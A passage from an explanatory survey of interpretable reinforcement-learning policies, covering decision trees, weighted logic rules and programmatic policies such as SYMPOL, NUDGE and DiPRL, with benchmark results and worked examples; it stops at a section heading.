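Marton and colleagues summarize the losses with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Values above 0.8 count as large. The average over the five tasks is 3.4 for the depth-5 trees, 3.1 for the hardened soft trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average understates its losses because its better test result on Mountain Car (−1.04) cancels the losses on Pendulum (0.47) and Lunar Lander (0.37). Its average without the signs is about 0.4, still far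 below those of the other trees.

A tree that loses little performance in conversion can still be a poor policy. SYMPOL's score of −57 on Lunar Lander is the best among the readable policies in the table, but almost 300 points below the network's. On Mountain Car and Acrobot, the depth-8 distilled trees did slightly better than SYMPOL. Marton and colleagues suggest that their method may not be ideal for tasks governed by physics, where the right action tends to depend on several quantities at once.

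Tree size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. SYMPOL's Lunar Lander trees had 55 nodes on average. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree for a lunar-landing task had 32 leaves, or 63 nodes, and scored 206. If the two set-ups are comparable, a good tree of about this size exists and SYMPOL didn't find it. VIPER didn't find one either in Marton and colleagues' experiments, scoring −200 at depth 5 and −169 at depth 8.

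SYMPOL did better in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds whose features are categories such as "wall" or "lava" instead of measurements. In a task that requires crossing a strip of lava through a gap, it scored 0.953, compared with 0.760 for the neural policy and 0.458 for a depth-5 distilled tree.

In another of these grid worlds, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL solved it, but the tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree checked where the goal was and could solve the changed versions. Neural policies failed in the same way, but, as in Pong, reading the tree had shown the researchers what to test.

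Training SYMPOL for a million steps took about 29 seconds on average on a graphics card, compared with 24 for a neural policy, so training time isn't an obstacle. The doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) uses the same straight-through method beyond reinforcement learning, for tables of data and for inputs of several kinds. It also extends the method to weighted groups of trees, which perform better but lose some readability. Its reinforcement-learning chapter covers SYMPOL and again uses control tasks and MiniGrid, so it doesn't show whether the method works on something as large as an Atari game.

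### Finding the best possible small tree

A learned tree may perform badly because no better tree of that size exists or because the algorithm failed to find one. The method in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) can sometimes determine which. It uses no gradients and formulates the whole search as one large optimization problem.

Their formulation uses a number x(s,a) for each state and action, which measures how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The total return is then a simple sum:

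maximize Σ x(s,a)·R(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*. To be consistent with the environment, the numbers must satisfy a condition for every state: the frequency of leaving it must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving there. Without further conditions, this is a standard way to find the best policy of any form.

Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables that fix which feature and threshold each node tests and which action each leaf selects. A further condition forces x(s,a) to be zero unless the leaf that *s* reaches selects *a*. A commercial solver then searches for the best tree while lowering an upper limit on the return that any tree of that size could achieve. When the best return found nearly equals this limit, the solver has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

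They tried this on 13 problems with between 16 and 2,424 states, using trees with at most seven tests and eight leaves. Even so, each problem had between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ possible trees. Within two hours, the solver proved that its tree was optimal for seven problems. The fastest, a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice, took 2 seconds, and the slowest, a stock-keeping problem with 101 states and 100 actions, took 2,533 seconds. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of states. A simplified blackjack game with 533 states took 408 seconds, while the solver ran out of time on a 12-by-12 ice grid with 144 states.

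On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any form scores 1, all seven proven trees scored at least 0.95, so using a small tree sacrificed little reward in these problems. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree with seven tests matched the optimal policy's score, whereas a tree that copied that policy exactly needed 68. Small trees could do worse on the six unproven problems, because a solver may finish sooner when a small tree comes close to the best policy.

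Given a perfect teacher and the same size limit, VIPER did clearly worse than the solver in several cases. On the 12-by-12 ice grid it scored 0.19, while the solver's best tree after two hours scored 0.68. The perfect teacher often crosses the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there. The small tree never got that far, and it had too few remaining leaves to avoid holes on the left. In another problem, the correct action depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds (an "exclusive or"). Neither condition alone helps predict the action, so CART's search for the purest split doesn't find the right first test. VIPER scored 0.34, while the solver found a perfect tree in 50 seconds.

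The hardened soft trees of Silva and colleagues did no better than a random policy on these problems, and Vos and Verwer left them out of the comparison. VIPER did better than the solver on the largest problem, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, scoring 0.80 against the solver's 0.43 after two hours.

The method's main restriction is that it needs a complete list of states and the exact probability of every transition, whereas PPO and VIPER can learn by interacting with the environment. Nobody could list every possible screen of Seaquest, so for large tasks the method is mainly useful as a benchmark. Researchers can use it on small problems to measure how far a learning algorithm falls short.

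### Paying to look at a feature

A third approach leaves both the neural network and the gradient in place and changes the task. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021), the agent doesn't see the state. It starts each decision knowing only the possible range of every feature and can pay a small penalty to ask whether a feature is above or below some value. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of a task in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards.)

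Suppose oxygen in Seaquest runs from 0 to 1 and is currently at 0.23. At first, the agent has only the full range, 0 to 1. It tests whether oxygen is at most 0.5, receives the penalty, and the range narrows to 0 to 0.5. The game does not advance during a test. The agent can then test oxygen again, test something else, or act, for example by going up. After it acts, the game moves on one step and all the ranges return to their full width.

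A policy that depends only on these ranges is a decision tree, even if a neural network computes it. To write the tree down, one gives the network the full ranges and records its choice. If the choice is a question, it becomes the first test, and the procedure repeats for each of the two possible answers. If the choice is a game action, it becomes a leaf. The resulting tree matches the network exactly. Training also favors short trees, because the penalty lowers the reward with every test.

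After every game action, the ranges return to full width, so the policy receives the same ranges whether the action led to a good state or a bad one. Topin and colleagues therefore give the full state to a second network that estimates values. Like SYMPOL's critic, this network is only needed during training and doesn't affect the readability of the tree.

They tested the idea on a version of cart-pole and two simple tasks of their own. In the first, a production task where some items require others, their trees earned about the same reward as VIPER's with an average depth of about 4 instead of 6. In the second, a car drives 50 units along a road with one slow lane and two faster lanes with potholes. The best version of their method earned 49.2 of 50 points, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. When the researchers limited the depth so that the tree couldn't avoid all the potholes, their method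 switched to the slow lane, whereas VIPER still imitated a teacher that dodged potholes, so its tree hit many of them. Even without a depth limit, the PPO version scored only 45.4 with about one test per tree, slightly more than the 45 points for staying in the slow lane.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, found a deeper problem. Hiding the state makes the task partially observable, and the policy can remember only the current ranges because a tree has no memory. Learning good policies of this kind is itself an open problem. In their seven toy tasks, the agent had to sort 16 data points into two classes. A tree with two levels of tests could do this perfectly, but neither the PPO version nor a related algorithm consistently found one.

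To find out why, the researchers replaced the neural networks with tables and computed every value exactly. This version always found the best tree. Replacing either table with a network made the results worse. With a neural policy, the reward soon settled below the optimum, and with neural value estimates, only some runs reached it. The PPO version commonly failed by producing a tree with no tests. A test lowers the reward immediately and raises it later only if the right further steps follow, which an untrained agent rarely takes. The agent therefore learns to stop testing before it discovers that tests can increase its reward.

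Kohler and colleagues also found a remedy for classification tasks, where the next data point doesn't depend on how the agent classified the last one. The mix of points behind a given set of ranges is therefore always the same. This means the ranges can serve as the full state of an ordinary, fully observable task, for which an algorithm provably approaches the best tree. But the number of possible ranges can grow as (2pd)^M, where d is the number of features, p the number of thresholds per question and M the number of questions in a row. With the 54 Seaquest features that INTERPRETER kept, one threshold and five questions, there could be up to about 15 billion ranges.

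The remedy doesn't carry over to games and control tasks, where actions influence what happens next. In Seaquest, an agent that surfaces early will rarely have less than half its oxygen, and when it does, it will usually be close to the surface. An agent that surfaces late will have that little oxygen in many dangerous situations far below the surface. The same answer to a question therefore implies different things as the policy improves. Kohler and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can provably find the best tree under those conditions.

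## Policies written as weighted logic rules

A decision tree takes a fixed list of features as input, with separate entries for each object on the screen. For example, the line that Kohler and colleagues added to their Seaquest program tests `diver_0.x`, the position of one diver. A tree that should react to any of four divers has to repeat the test for each one, and if a later level shows a fifth diver, the tree has no feature for it. Logic rules use variables, so a single rule can cover any number of divers.

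### Predicates, variables and rules

A predicate is a concept written as a logical property or relation, such as `left_of`. A predicate with its arguments filled in is an atom. In `left_of(diver1, player)`, both arguments are particular objects, so the atom is either true or false in the current state. In `left_of(D, P)`, the capital letters are variables that can stand for any object.

A rule combines an action with a list of conditions:

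```
left(P) :- type(P, player), type(D, diver), left_of(D, P)
```

Under this rule, the agent goes left if P is the player, D is a diver, and D is to the left of P. To apply the rule, a program tries every object in place of P and D and checks whether some combination satisfies all the conditions, so the same rule works with one diver or forty. Rules with variables belong to first-order logic, while an ordinary decision tree can only test its fixed features.

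Several rules may lead to the same action for different reasons. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a small game, GetOut, where the agent must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding an enemy. One rule sends the agent right if it has no key and the key is to the right. Another sends it right if it has the key and the door is to the right.

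### Early relational learners

Relational reinforcement learning, which describes a task through objects and relations, is older than deep learning. Payani and Fekri (2020), in *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming*, credit Džeroski and colleagues with one of the first practical versions, which the group improved in 2001. It combined Q-learning with an algorithm that grows trees whose tests are logical atoms with variables. In the standard test problem, the agent had to stack or unstack blocks, and the program received each state as a ready-made list of facts.

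In *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013, first published in 2002), Yoon, Fern and Givan instead learned decision lists, which are ordered lists of rules where the first applicable rule determines the action. Each rule applies an action to any object of a certain class, for example "pick up any clear block that belongs on the table but isn't there". They solved small problems with a planning program, then used a greedy search to find rules that agreed with its solutions.

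A single list trained on problems with six blocks solved 91% of problems with 20 blocks. In a delivery task, a single list trained with three packages and four vehicles solved 93% of problems with 20 packages and 14 vehicles. In the hardest block task, a single list solved only 42%. A vote among nine lists raised this to 97%, but Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that such a group is difficult to analyze. Policies written by hand solved every problem in all six tasks and took fewer steps, although their writers could use a richer language than the learner could.

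### From truth values to an action

These early methods searched over discrete rules. A rule that either applies or doesn't is hard to train with gradients, for the same reason as a sharp test in a tree. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) solved this problem with differentiable forward reasoning, which they adapted from supervised learning. Forward reasoning starts from known facts and applies rules to derive new ones. In the differentiable version, facts can be partly true and rules have adjustable weights.

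First, a valuation function gives every fact a truth value between 0 and 1. For `closeby`, it might compute this value from the distance between two objects. The program then multiplies the values of a rule's conditions. Suppose that in GetOut, the facts "object 1 is the agent", "object 2 is an enemy" and "objects 1 and 2 are close together" have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The conditions of the rule "jump if an enemy is close" then have a combined value of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. If several pairs of objects could satisfy the rule, the program merges their values with a soft version of "or".

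Next, the program multiplies the result by the rule's weight and combines all the rules for the same action. Here is an invented example for Seaquest, with a single condition per rule:

| Rule | Weight | Truth value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up if oxygen is empty | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.073 |
| Up if a diver is above | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| Left if a diver is to the left | 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.248 |

A simple way to combine the two rules for "up" is the probabilistic sum, a + b − ab. This gives 0.073 + 0.378 − 0.028, or about 0.42, while "left" scores about 0.25. The probabilistic sum is a simplification, since methods differ in how they combine rules. Jiang and Luo mostly use this sum, but the method of Delfosse and colleagues, called NUDGE, uses a smooth approximation of the maximum:

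γ · log Σ exp(xᵢ/γ)

With a small γ, "up" scores about 0.38, because only the strongest reason counts. Both methods can also repeat the procedure, so that one rule's conclusion can serve as a condition in another.

NUDGE then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e raised to its score. If "up" and "left" were the only actions, scores of 0.42 and 0.25 would make the submarine go up 54% of the time. Payani and Fekri first multiply the scores by a large constant, such as 10, which would raise this to 85%. The rules and weights are the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to know this step to predict what the agent will do.

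Every step is differentiable, so a policy-gradient algorithm can adjust the weights. If the submarine goes up and does better than expected, the algorithm raises the score for "up" by changing each weight according to its effect on that score. This effect is 0.9 × (1 − 0.073), or about 0.83, for the diver rule and 0.1 × (1 − 0.378), or about 0.06, for the oxygen rule. The diver rule therefore gets about 13 times as much credit, which makes sense because the tank was nearly full.

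In the three-line policy for Seaquest, the oxygen test always took precedence. Weighted rules lose this advantage because no rule overrides another. If the tank is empty, no diver is above and the diver to the left is still there, "up" scores 0.73 and "left" 0.25. With the plain softmax, the submarine would still go left 38% of the time. Always taking the action with the highest score would fix this case, but several weaker rules for "left" could together outweigh the oxygen rule.

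### Candidate rules from templates

Gradients can adjust the weights of rules, but the rules have to exist first. Jiang and Luo use templates to generate them. A template sets how many arguments a predicate has, how many extra variables may appear in its conditions, and whether the conditions may include predicates that the program creates itself. The program then generates every rule that fits the template.

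In the block tasks, the predicates `on(X,Y)`, `top(X)` and `isFloor(X)` describe the state, and the action is `move(X,Y)`. With one extra variable and no invented predicates, there are 15 possible atoms and 105 ways to choose two of them as conditions. The weights of all these candidates sum to 1, and training shifts weight toward the useful ones.

Jiang and Luo also chose the last step to make the policy easier to read. If the scores of all actions sum to less than 1, the policy divides the remainder evenly among the actions. In the Seaquest example, 0.33 would be left over, so "up" would have a probability of 59% and "left" 41%. To stop acting at random, the agent has to push the weights of good rules toward 1. With ordinary normalization, it would only have to score good actions higher than the others, and the researchers found that this led to "tricky" policies.

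The agent trained with four blocks, always from the same starting position, and was then tested with more blocks without retraining. In a separate task, the agent walks along a cliff on a 5-by-5 grid while wind sometimes pushes it down. The table shows the average returns for some of these tests.

| Task | Logic rules | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack 4 blocks (training) | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
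| Unstack 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Stack 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Stack 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Windy cliff (training) | 0.663 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
| Windy cliff, start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff, 7-by-7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

The network solved the four-block training tasks perfectly but failed completely with seven blocks. In most of the block tests, it also failed when the researchers only rearranged the original four. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of logic, because a network that always starts from the same position in training can memorize a route. On the windy cliff, the wind probably exposed the network to more positions during training, and it did better than the rules from all three new starting points. The rules kept a clear advantage on larger grids, where a policy has to apply what it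 learned to positions that didn't exist in training.

The learned rules are short but take some work to read. The stacking rules use four invented predicates, labelled `pred1` to `pred4`. Jiang and Luo worked out that the final rule moves a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high, but they couldn't find a meaningful interpretation for `pred1`. They also found that no rule applies when all the blocks are on the floor, which is how the training task starts, so the agent has to begin with random moves.

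In the cliff task without wind, the rule for "left" requires a number that is its own successor. No such number exists, so the rule means "never go left".

### Letting a neural teacher choose the candidates

The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so generating all of them soon becomes impractical. NUDGE uses a trained neural policy to narrow down the search. It starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy", and creates new versions by adding one condition at a time. It then gives each version R a score based on recorded states:

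score(R) = (1/N) · Σ π_teacher(s) · π_R(s)

Here π_R is a policy with R as its only rule, and the product of the two sets of action probabilities is high when both favor the same action. Dividing by N, which measures how often the conditions of R hold in the recorded states, penalizes vague rules that apply almost everywhere. NUDGE keeps the best k rules, extends them further, and repeats the process.

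The teacher only helps to select candidate rules. NUDGE learns their weights from reward, with the help of a neural critic. It can therefore depart from its teacher where a different mix of rules gets more reward, but it can't use a rule that the search discarded. The recordings also limit the search. If the teacher never jumped, all the rules for jumping would get the same score, and the search would choose among them at random.

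Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on GetOut and two other small games. In 3Fishes, the agent eats a smaller fish and dodges a bigger one, and in Loot, it collects keys and opens chests. NUDGE scored higher than a neural PPO agent in 3Fishes, varied less in GetOut and learned faster in Loot. It trained for 800,000 steps in each game, not counting the training of its teacher, while the neural agent needed 5 million in Loot. With guidance, six rules in 3Fishes and eight in Loot performed better than 30 and 40 rules without it.

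NUDGE outscored a neural agent trained with deep Q-learning in the Atari game Asterix, with about 6,259 points, and roughly matched it in the Atari game Freeway, with 21.4. But human experts supplied the candidate rules for both games, so these results are little evidence of how well the search works.

The weights were essential. When the researchers kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the agent scored 0.51 in Loot, about the same as random play (0.57), compared with 5.66 for the trained version. Someone who reads the rules without the weights may therefore misjudge how the agent behaves.

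The researchers then changed the games without retraining the agents. In a larger version of GetOut with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.60 and the neural agent scored −20.88, barely better than random. A rule such as "jump if an enemy is close" applies whether there is one enemy or five. When the chests in Loot had different colors, NUDGE scored 5.63 and the neural agent scored 0.83.

In a third test, the researchers changed 3Fishes so that color, instead of size, determined which fish the agent could eat. They replaced "is bigger" with "same color" in NUDGE's rules, and NUDGE scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for the neural agent. Being easy to edit is an advantage of rules, but this test was less fair than the first two because the neural agent received no information about the change.

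The published rules for 3Fishes also show that labels can mislead a reader. The researchers named the rules after their apparent purpose to make them clearer. Two of them, "down to dodge" (weight 0.445) and "up to eat" (weight 0.601), have exactly the same conditions: the other fish is bigger than the agent and to its left. The agent can't eat a bigger fish, so the second label is wrong, but a reader has to check the conditions to notice.

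### Stacked logic layers

In NUDGE's policies, the weights of the selected rules range from 0.27 to nearly 1. When weight is spread over several candidates, keeping only the top rules changes the policy, much as hardening changes a soft tree. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Differentiable Logic Machines* that rules extracted this way may not generalize. Their method is designed to produce an exact logic program at the end of training.

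"Differentiable Logic Machines" places the weights on predicates instead of whole rules. Each layer of its network builds new predicates from those in the layer below. A new predicate usually combines two existing ones with "and" (their product) or "or" (their probabilistic sum), and a softmax for each position determines which predicate goes there. Other operations add negation, swap arguments, or turn a relation into a statement about some or all objects. For example, `on(X,Y)` can become "X is on something".

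Choosing the two predicates in a rule separately, rather than weighting every possible pair, reduces the number of weights for each new predicate from 4,950 to 200 when there are 100 predicates to choose from. Stacking layers produces longer rules.

During training, the method adds noise to the choices and gradually makes them sharper. At the end, it keeps only the top choice in each position and discards everything that the final predicate doesn't use. In a task where the agent has to put one particular block on another, the simplified program was:

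```
move(A,B) :- (goal_on(A,B) or is_floor(B)), not on(A,B), top(A)
```

Under this rule, the agent can either move any uncovered block to the floor or move the correct block onto its target. When several moves satisfy the rule, the agent picks one at random.

Zimmer and colleagues compared their method with that of Jiang and Luo. Both methods solved the three original block tasks every time. In a sorting task, the agent swaps elements of a list. After training on lists of up to 15 elements, the new method sorted every list of 50. The older method sorted 97% of lists with 10 elements and ran out of memory with 50.

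Learning and readability conflicted on harder tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph or rearranging numbered blocks to match a model. Agents had to learn these tasks in stages, beginning with a few objects. If the choices became sharp early, the program solved the small version but could no longer adapt to larger ones. If they stayed soft, the agent learned all the stages, but the researchers couldn't turn the result into a working program.

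For the path task, they partly solved the problem by freezing a readable program after each stage and training a new one on top of it. The final program succeeded on 72.8% of graphs with 10 nodes and 24.4% of those with 50, while the soft version succeeded on all of them. For the numbered blocks, training on reward produced no readable policy, but imitating a teacher on problems with seven blocks produced one that solved problems with 50. It needed four stacked programs of eight layers each. As with trees, a good readable policy existed, but the algorithm didn't find it from reward alone.

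### Memory, vocabulary and timing

A rule may cover any number of objects, but the computer still has to consider all of them. With 30 objects, a predicate with two arguments yields 900 facts and one with three arguments yields 27,000. The number of ways to fill in a rule's variables grows just as quickly. Zimmer and colleagues measured the memory their trained network needed to identify grandparents in a family tree. It rose from 2 megabytes for 10 people to about 1 gigabyte for 100 and more than 2 gigabytes for 130. Extracting the logic program reduces the memory needed, but it still grows with the same power of the number of objects.

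People also have to supply predicates for the rules. For NUDGE, they listed six predicates for GetOut, eight for Loot and nine for 3Fishes, and specified how often each could appear in a rule. Jiang and Luo's program can form new predicates only by combining the ones it receives.

Payani and Fekri's experiments show how much knowledge goes into such a list. In one task, an agent on a 12-by-12 grid finds keys and opens locked boxes. Their logic agent solved the version without dead ends after 700 episodes, while a neural agent hadn't solved it after 100 million. But the researchers had given the logic agent definitions of an "item" and a "locked" item, while the neural agent had no background knowledge. When they also required every move to lead to an item, the logic agent learned about four times as fast. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much good background knowledge helps.

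Missing predicates are a particular problem for actions that need precise timing. NUDGE's six predicates for GetOut describe an object's type, whether it is close, whether it is to the left or right, and whether the agent has the key, but not how anything moves. The rule for jumping therefore can't distinguish an approaching enemy from a retreating one, or a fast enemy from a slow one. The timing of the jump depends entirely on the distance that counts as "close". A person could add predicates for speed and direction, but a well-timed jump depends on how distance and speed combine, which is easier to express as a formula than as a list of predicates. Delfosse and colleagues built their own games partly because they considered Atari games tests of reflexes rather than logic. BlendRL, which builds on rules of this kind, uses a neural network for such reactions.

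## Policies written as programs

Unlike a list of predicates, a program can contain a formula. In GetOut, for example, the agent could jump when `distance / speed < 0.5`, which handles fast and slow enemies with one test. A program can also repeat a step until something changes, or compare a sensor's current reading with an earlier one. INTERPRETER's policies make little use of these features because they are decision trees written in Python.

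### What the language fixes

Researchers rarely search through all possible programs, because almost all of them do nothing useful. They first define a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task. Its grammar is a list of replacement rules, such as these for cart-pole:

```
Program    →  Action   or   if Condition then Program else Program
Condition  →  a weighted sum of the features is above 0
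Action     →  left   or   right
```

A search starts with the word "Program" and applies rules until nothing is left to replace. It can find only policies made of nested if statements that end in "left" or "right". Training cannot produce a loop because no rule introduces one.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used a language with loops. It comes from Karel, a grid world for teaching beginners to program, where an agent walks around and picks up or puts down markers. The language has five actions and five tests, which cover the cell in front, the cells to the left and right, and whether a marker is present. Here is an invented example:

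```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:
        pickMarker
    move
```

This program walks to the next wall on a grid of any size, collecting markers on the way. A careful reader can also see that it never checks the last cell before the wall, which is a mistake.

The language has no variables, so a program can't store a count of its markers or a map of where it has been. Its only memory is the line it has reached. That still helps on a staircase, where the agent can see the same surroundings going up and coming down. The tests are just as restrictive, since a policy can't react to a cell two steps away. They also make the program easy to read, because someone has already written the code behind plain phrases such as `frontIsClear`.

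### One condition and two controllers

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) needed more arithmetic because they wanted programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The car has 29 sensors, and the program sets the steering and acceleration. Programs in their language can look up earlier sensor readings and add up recent ones. To narrow the search, they added a "sketch", a stricter grammar that allows only feedback controllers joined by if statements.

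The controllers are of a standard engineering type called PID (proportional, integral, derivative). A PID controller compares a measurement with a target and reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error. The search found this program for the acceleration, rewritten here in a shorter form:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:   acceleration = PID(0.44)
else:                           acceleration = PID(0.40)

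PID(target) =  3.97 * (target - RPM)
            +  0.01 * (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
            + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the center line, with the edges of the track at −1 and 1, and RPM is the scaled engine speed. The program's target engine speed is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle. If the car is there and RPM has been steady at 0.40, the first term is 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16, and the others add almost nothing, so the car accelerates gently. If RPM has instead just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term contributes −0.49 and the total is about −0.33, so the car eases off. A reader can trace these steps, but the program doesn't show why the last factor is 48.79.

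The search method, neurally directed program search, first trains a neural network as a teacher. It then lists short program templates, sets their numerical parameters with Bayesian optimization (which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try), and looks for programs whose outputs are close to the teacher's. It starts from the program with the highest reward among these and repeatedly moves to the close variant that best matches the teacher, until the reward stops rising. As in DAgger, the current program chooses the actions, and the teacher gives the action it would take in each state the program reaches.

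Without those extra labels, the search found no program in 12 hours that could finish the race. The same happened without the sketch. Without the teacher, the search found a program for the easier of the two training tracks, but its laps took more than twice as long. The condition mattered less. A program with no if statement was 0.04 seconds slower per lap on the easier track and about 6 seconds slower on the harder one.

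The researchers also blocked half the readings from the two sensors that the acceleration program uses. On the easier track, the program still drove 1,976 meters before crashing, compared with 21 for its teacher. The researchers could prove that when the engine speed barely changes over six readings, the program's acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between steps. The teacher was too large for the verification tools of the time to check.

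### Does the program transfer because it is a program?

Verma and colleagues' programs completed all four tracks that neither policy had seen, while the neural policies crashed on every one. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. On the training tracks, the programs take 13% and 45% longer per lap than the neural policies, and a slower car can take an unfamiliar sharp turn more safely.

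To test this, they trained neural policies with a reward that gives half as much credit for speed along the track. The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages show how many of the cautious networks that had learned the training track also completed the new one.

| Track | Program | Neural, original reward | Neural, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
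| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

On Aalborg and the two tracks that go with it, the cautious networks were even faster than the program, but they were harder to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish a lap on the first track, and only 4 of 15 on Aalborg. Still, the result undermines the claim that a network can't transfer between these tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would lose their advantage if the search could find faster ones, which would mean that the advantage came partly from the optimizer's failure to find them.

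### PROPEL keeps the teacher close to the program

The gap of almost 50 seconds on Aalborg has another possible cause: the teacher may drive in ways that no program in the sketch can reproduce. In the corridor example, too, a teacher that knew nothing of its student's limits set a bad example. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build each new teacher around the current program. Their method, PROPEL, alternates two steps:

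1. **Update.** Keep the program π fixed and add a neural network f to its output, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s). Train f on reward with a policy gradient.
2. **Project.** Search for a new program that imitates h, using DAgger to collect the examples.

Suppose the program steers 0.30 in some state, the network's output is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The combined policy then steers 0.35, so the next program only has to change its output in that state by 0.05 to match it. The gradient step changes only the network, so it doesn't need the program's derivative. The projection discards the network, so the policy at the end of each round is purely a program.

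The theory behind PROPEL limits how much the programs lose on average, compared with the best program in the language. After T rounds, the loss is at most of the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the gradient, ε the error in the projection and β the bias in the gradient. Running more rounds shrinks the 1/T term, and the other errors don't build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a lot to ask of a task where a small steering error can end in a crash.

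PROPEL's acceleration program for TORCS has the same structure as the earlier one, but its targets are 0.45 and 0.39 and its central band is 11 times as wide. Verma and colleagues report that PROPEL performed significantly better than earlier program-learning methods in three control tasks, including TORCS.

### Programs that harden during training

In every round, PROPEL has to search for a program that fits examples. In 2022, Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu published a method that needs neither this search nor a neural teacher, because the program itself is differentiable. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes this method under the name π-PRL and tries to fix its main weakness.

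Soft decision trees make the tests gradual but have a fixed shape, while π-PRL makes the shape gradual too. Wherever the grammar allows either an action or another if statement, the soft program contains both, each with its own probability. The policy is the weighted average of all the possible programs, and a policy gradient adjusts the probabilities along with the weights in the conditions. Partway through training, π-PRL keeps the most probable option at each point, makes the conditions sharp and fine-tunes the remaining program.

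Extracting a program from the soft one can ruin the policy, much as hardening ruined the soft trees on Lunar Lander. In a task where a simulated runner has to clear hurdles, the soft program scored 250 and the extracted program scored −849. Fine-tuning raised that to −444 but couldn't restore the branches that extraction had removed.

DiPRL makes the choice of structure gradually less uncertain during training. It measures the uncertainty as entropy:

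H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each path through the soft program. If two paths have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67, and keeping only the first throws away 40% of the policy. At 0.999 and 0.001, H is 0.008 and the loss is 0.1%. In general, the discarded share is never larger than H. Hu and colleagues show that the return then changes by at most

Δ/(1 − γ) × discarded share

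where Δ is the largest difference in value between what the extraction keeps and what it removes. At γ = 0.99, this is 40Δ in the first case and 0.1Δ in the second.

The algorithm maximizes the return subject to H staying below a small target. It automatically adjusts how strongly it pushes H down, because pushing too hard early on locks in a bad program and pushing too little leaves the behavior spread over several branches. No fixed strength worked well on all tasks. But the bound covers only the choice of structure. The conditions in the derivation remain gradual, so the bound doesn't limit the effect of turning a 55% "yes" into a definite one.

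The final programs performed well in the experiments. The table shows average rewards over three runs, with programs and trees limited to a depth of 6.

| Task | Neural PPO | VIPER tree | π-PRL, fine-tuned | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| Runner with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | −444 | 724 |
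| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 |

PPO failed on both robot tasks, so VIPER had no good teacher to imitate. In the maze, π-PRL's soft program scored 363 before extraction, so DiPRL's discrete program still earned less reward than the soft one. The Lunar Lander scores aren't comparable with those of Marton and colleagues, whose VIPER trees did far worse.

For cart-pole, DiPRL found a program with a single condition that reaches the maximum score of 500:

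```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:  left
else:                                                                            right
```

This is an oblique test, and the signs of its weights make sense: the cart goes left when the pole leans or swings far enough to the left. Several such tests in a row, each with its own weights for every feature, are harder to follow. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether people understand the programs. They also point out that their grammar has only if statements, so a task that needs a loop may produce a readable but mediocre policy.

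### Choosing between factory rules

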